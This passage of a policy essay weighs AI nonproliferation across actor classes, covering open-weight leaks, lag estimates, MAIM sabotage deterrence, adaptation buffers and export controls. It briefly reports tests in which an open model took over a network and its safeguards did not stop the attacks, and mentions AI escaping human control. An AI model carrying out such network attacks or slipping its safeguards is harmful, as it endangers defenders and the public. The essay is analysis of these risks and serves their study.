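| China | Kimi K3 took over the network once in ten attempts in July | Already true |
| Other states | None is credibly on a path to independent frontier AI | Probably false if they must train the model; true if a downloaded one counts |
| A second large company | OpenAI made a similar jump in the same month as Anthropic | True almost at once |
| A small firm | It can rent a strong model or pay a host to run Kimi K3 | True for using a model, false for training one |
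| A criminal group | Kimi K3's weights are public, and its safeguards did not stop it from attacking in tests | True for a skilled gang; doubtful for a typical one |

One takeover in ten attempts is a low standard, and repeated attempts make up for a weaker model only while the failures go unnoticed. Suppose each failure has a 50% chance of alerting defenders, who then shut the attacker out. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would eventually get in with probability 0.1/(1 − 0.45), or about 18%. For a model that succeeds 70% of the time, as the best closed one did, the probability would be 0.7/(1 − 0.15), or about 82%. The gang with Kimi K3 would then be much less likely to get into a defended network than someone with the best closed model.

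It is less certain when a downloadable model will be as reliable as the best closed ones. By October, GLM-5.3 scored about as well on Epoch AI's hacking index as closed models from about March or April, but that index doesn't test models on this network. If the sentence is about the frontier instead, it is false for nearly everyone, including China unless China closes the gap completely by April 2027.

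### Why people confuse the cases

People confuse building AI with using it partly because they borrow the vocabulary of nuclear weapons. Nearly all the actors that build, hold and can use nuclear weapons are the same few states, because no one rents the weapons out, so people who discuss nuclear proliferation seldom need to separate building from using. Zheng explains in the Brookings collection that the nuclear regime dealt with terrorists indirectly, by making governments control materials and institutions on their territory. He doubts this can work for AI, because so much of the technology is already in civilian use.

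*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips as governments treat enriched uranium, to keep the chips from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. A state such as North Korea might want thousands of chips for a data centre, and inspectors could look for an order of that size, whereas a terrorist cell might need only the chips in one rented server.

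Toner uses a thought experiment to explain where the comparison with uranium fails. In it, a bomb needs less uranium, and less enrichment, every year. Governments could control the material at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The computing power needed for a fixed level of AI capability falls in this way. She thinks something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later.

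Lag figures add to the confusion. In 2026, three different comparisons all produced a gap of about six months:

- David Bellamy put his employer's model six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, in WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026). He works at the Institute of Foundation Models, which the United Arab Emirates backs.
- The US government's testers put a leading Chinese model about six months behind American ones, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.
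- Casper used six months for the gap between downloadable and closed models.

The three lags don't confirm one another, because the first is about a competitor's product, the second about a rival state and the third about what a criminal could download. Global Times also cites Stanford's *AI Index* for a performance gap of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models. We can't convert that gap into a lag in months without knowing how fast the scores were rising.

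Speakers also have a stake in which actor people worry about. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models, according to Lawfare. Nvidia sells the chips that run such models. Amodei called for a slowdown and also asked for tighter chip controls on China and action against distillation, both of which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning trying to use rules to hold back newer rivals. Cohere, a Canadian developer that would lose from a freeze, told NPR that a slowdown would lock in the leaders' advantage.

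These people may still be right, but all of this gives them reasons to talk about whichever actor suits their argument. A company that wants to publish weights can talk about China, which might steal them anyway, and one that sells hosted access can talk about terrorists. Toner suspects that some supporters of nonproliferation mainly fear that AI will escape human control, but talk about terrorists because that sounds more respectable. This makes them seem to want permanent restrictions on everyone, when many would be satisfied with a delay of a year or two.

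### When the classes belong together

There is still a good case for considering all these actors together, because a model can pass quickly from the strongest to the weakest. LLaMA leaked within a week of Meta's announcement, and from then on anyone could use a model that only a large company could have trained. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that nobody can recall a model after its release. A government could also give a model's weights to an armed group it supports, and the group would then need neither the money to train a model nor the skill to steal one.

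A single release or leak can put a dangerous model within reach of small groups. Suppose ten developers have such a model, and each has an independent 10% chance per year of publishing it or having it leaked. The chance that at least one model gets out within a year is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. With three developers it is 27%. Someone worried only about terrorists therefore has a reason to care how many companies and states can train such a model.

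Qi Haotian, another contributor to the Brookings collection, similarly argues that an agreement between two governments can't cover everything that matters, because models, data, cloud services and skilled people move through networks of states, companies and individual developers. A delay is also of little use if defenders can't act in time. If open models follow closed ones by six months and a hospital needs two years to replace its computers, the hospital will still be exposed for 18 months.

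These links are a good reason to plan for several classes together, but they don't make proliferation inevitable. Weights spread only if somebody publishes them, fails to protect them or hands them over, and other people can try to prevent each of these. The developers' decisions also aren't independent. A strict Chinese export rule would affect every developer in China at once, so the chance of a release could fall much faster than calculated.

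### Responses to great powers

Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of the inevitability argument for great powers but reject it for terrorists. They expect a voluntary moratorium between states to fail because militaries want the dangerous abilities that would trigger the moratorium, and neither side could verify that the other had stopped.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If a state seems close to building an AI that would let it dominate its rivals, or that might escape its control, the rivals sabotage the project. They might start with spying, then secretly spoil a training run, then openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply. As a last resort they might bomb the data centre. A state that expects this has little reason to try for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues think states could hardly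 protect themselves, since an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and would still be open to hackers and disloyal staff.

Threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects would deter rivals only if states could tell which projects were dangerous. A data centre that serves ordinary customers looks much like one training a model that would give a decisive advantage, and developers can spread a training run over several sites. A government might attack the wrong data centre, or mistake an ordinary equipment failure for sabotage and retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections, agreed steps of escalation and data centres far from cities to reduce these risks. But all of these measures require cooperation between states that are preparing to sabotage each other.

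Sabotage also only delays a project. Under MAIM, the delay is valuable if states use it to agree on inspections and safer development. A delay that affects only one side could be harmful. Hendrycks and colleagues expect superpowers to refuse to accept a large disadvantage in AI, so chip controls that left China far behind might give it a stronger motive to attack American data centres. Someone who mainly wants the United States to stay ahead would consider the same delay a success.

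### Responses to rival companies

Delaying a rival company mainly affects competition. Bellamy argues that if the industry froze, whoever had the strongest model at that point would dominate the market. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, warns that smaller companies would then have to sell themselves to a leader or close. WKAR reports that four customers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow down. A delay could greatly benefit the leading companies and leave their customers with worse products. It would benefit the public only if the leaders used the time to make their models safer, or if having fewer capable developers reduced the chances of a dangerous release.

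### Responses to small groups

Hendrycks and colleagues expect deterrence to work poorly against terrorists, who are less predictable than states, so they want to limit terrorists' access to AI capabilities by tracking chips, protecting model weights and building safeguards into models. Toner doesn't object to these measures in themselves, but she thinks the aim of keeping a fixed level of capability from terrorists indefinitely is unachievable and dangerous to freedom. As that level gets cheaper to reach, she argues, governments would have to watch more and more people to enforce the limit. This criticism doesn't apply to MAIM.

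She proposes treating the time between a frontier model and its widely available equivalent as an "adaptation buffer", in which society prepares for what attackers will soon be able to do. Power grids and hospitals could get help with security. To prepare for biological attacks, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring. Developers can lengthen the buffer by publishing weights later, and better forecasts lengthen it by letting people start preparing before the dangerous model exists.

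A delay prevents a larger share of attacks if defences are improving. Suppose a newly available model would lead to 20 successful attacks a year. If defenders do nothing, a six-month delay prevents 10 of the 200 attacks that would otherwise happen over ten years, or 5%. Now suppose that defenders start work when the frontier model appears, and halve the rate of successful attacks every six months. There would then be about 14 attacks in total without a delay, and a six-month delay would halve that to about seven.

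Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short. AI might improve so fast that several new dangers arrive together. A new technique might also suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, in which case there might be no buffer at all.

The United States and China have a common interest here, even while they compete at the frontier. The Brookings essays came out of a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have held since 2019. Chan suggests that the two countries adopt common safeguards, share information about people who try to misuse models, and set up a hotline in case a group attacks one country and makes the attack look like the other's. Common safeguards would prevent "safety arbitrage", in which criminals choose the country with the weaker rules.

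How long criminals must wait for a dangerous ability depends on the shortest delay by any developer. If American developers held it back for 12 months and Chinese developers for three, a criminal would wait three months. If both held it back for 12 months, the criminal would wait that long unless somebody in a third country published sooner. Zheng cites this kind of gap as a reason to extend any agreement beyond the two countries. The two governments' first official talks on AI, in May 2024, produced nothing substantial, which isn't encouraging. Michael O'Hanlon, another contributor, adds that AI is harder to inspect than nuclear weapons because laboratories and computers don't occupy large, distinctive sites.

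Export controls on open-weight models work poorly against small groups unless they take effect before publication. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, writes that controls can still work after developers lose control of the weights, but "only at the right chokepoints". For a great power, one such chokepoint is probably the supply of chips, because a state needs very many chips to run a model at scale. A small group needs few chips and can rent them, so the decision to publish is the most important chokepoint for it.

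According to another article in Just Security, export controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, and would still do little about misuse at home. An American gang could use an American model without any export taking place. Stopping an American release would also delay access only until somebody else published an equally capable model. That delay would be about three months for a model three months ahead of every published rival, and there would be no delay for a model that is already behind.

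Tech Policy Press opposes a ban on open models but wants their developers to have the same duty to reduce risks as everyone else. A developer could meet such a duty by removing dangerous skills from a model before publishing it, as Moonshot tried to do with K3.1 Pro. Small firms would still have a useful model, and criminals would have to restore the missing skills or wait for a less careful developer to release a model that has them.
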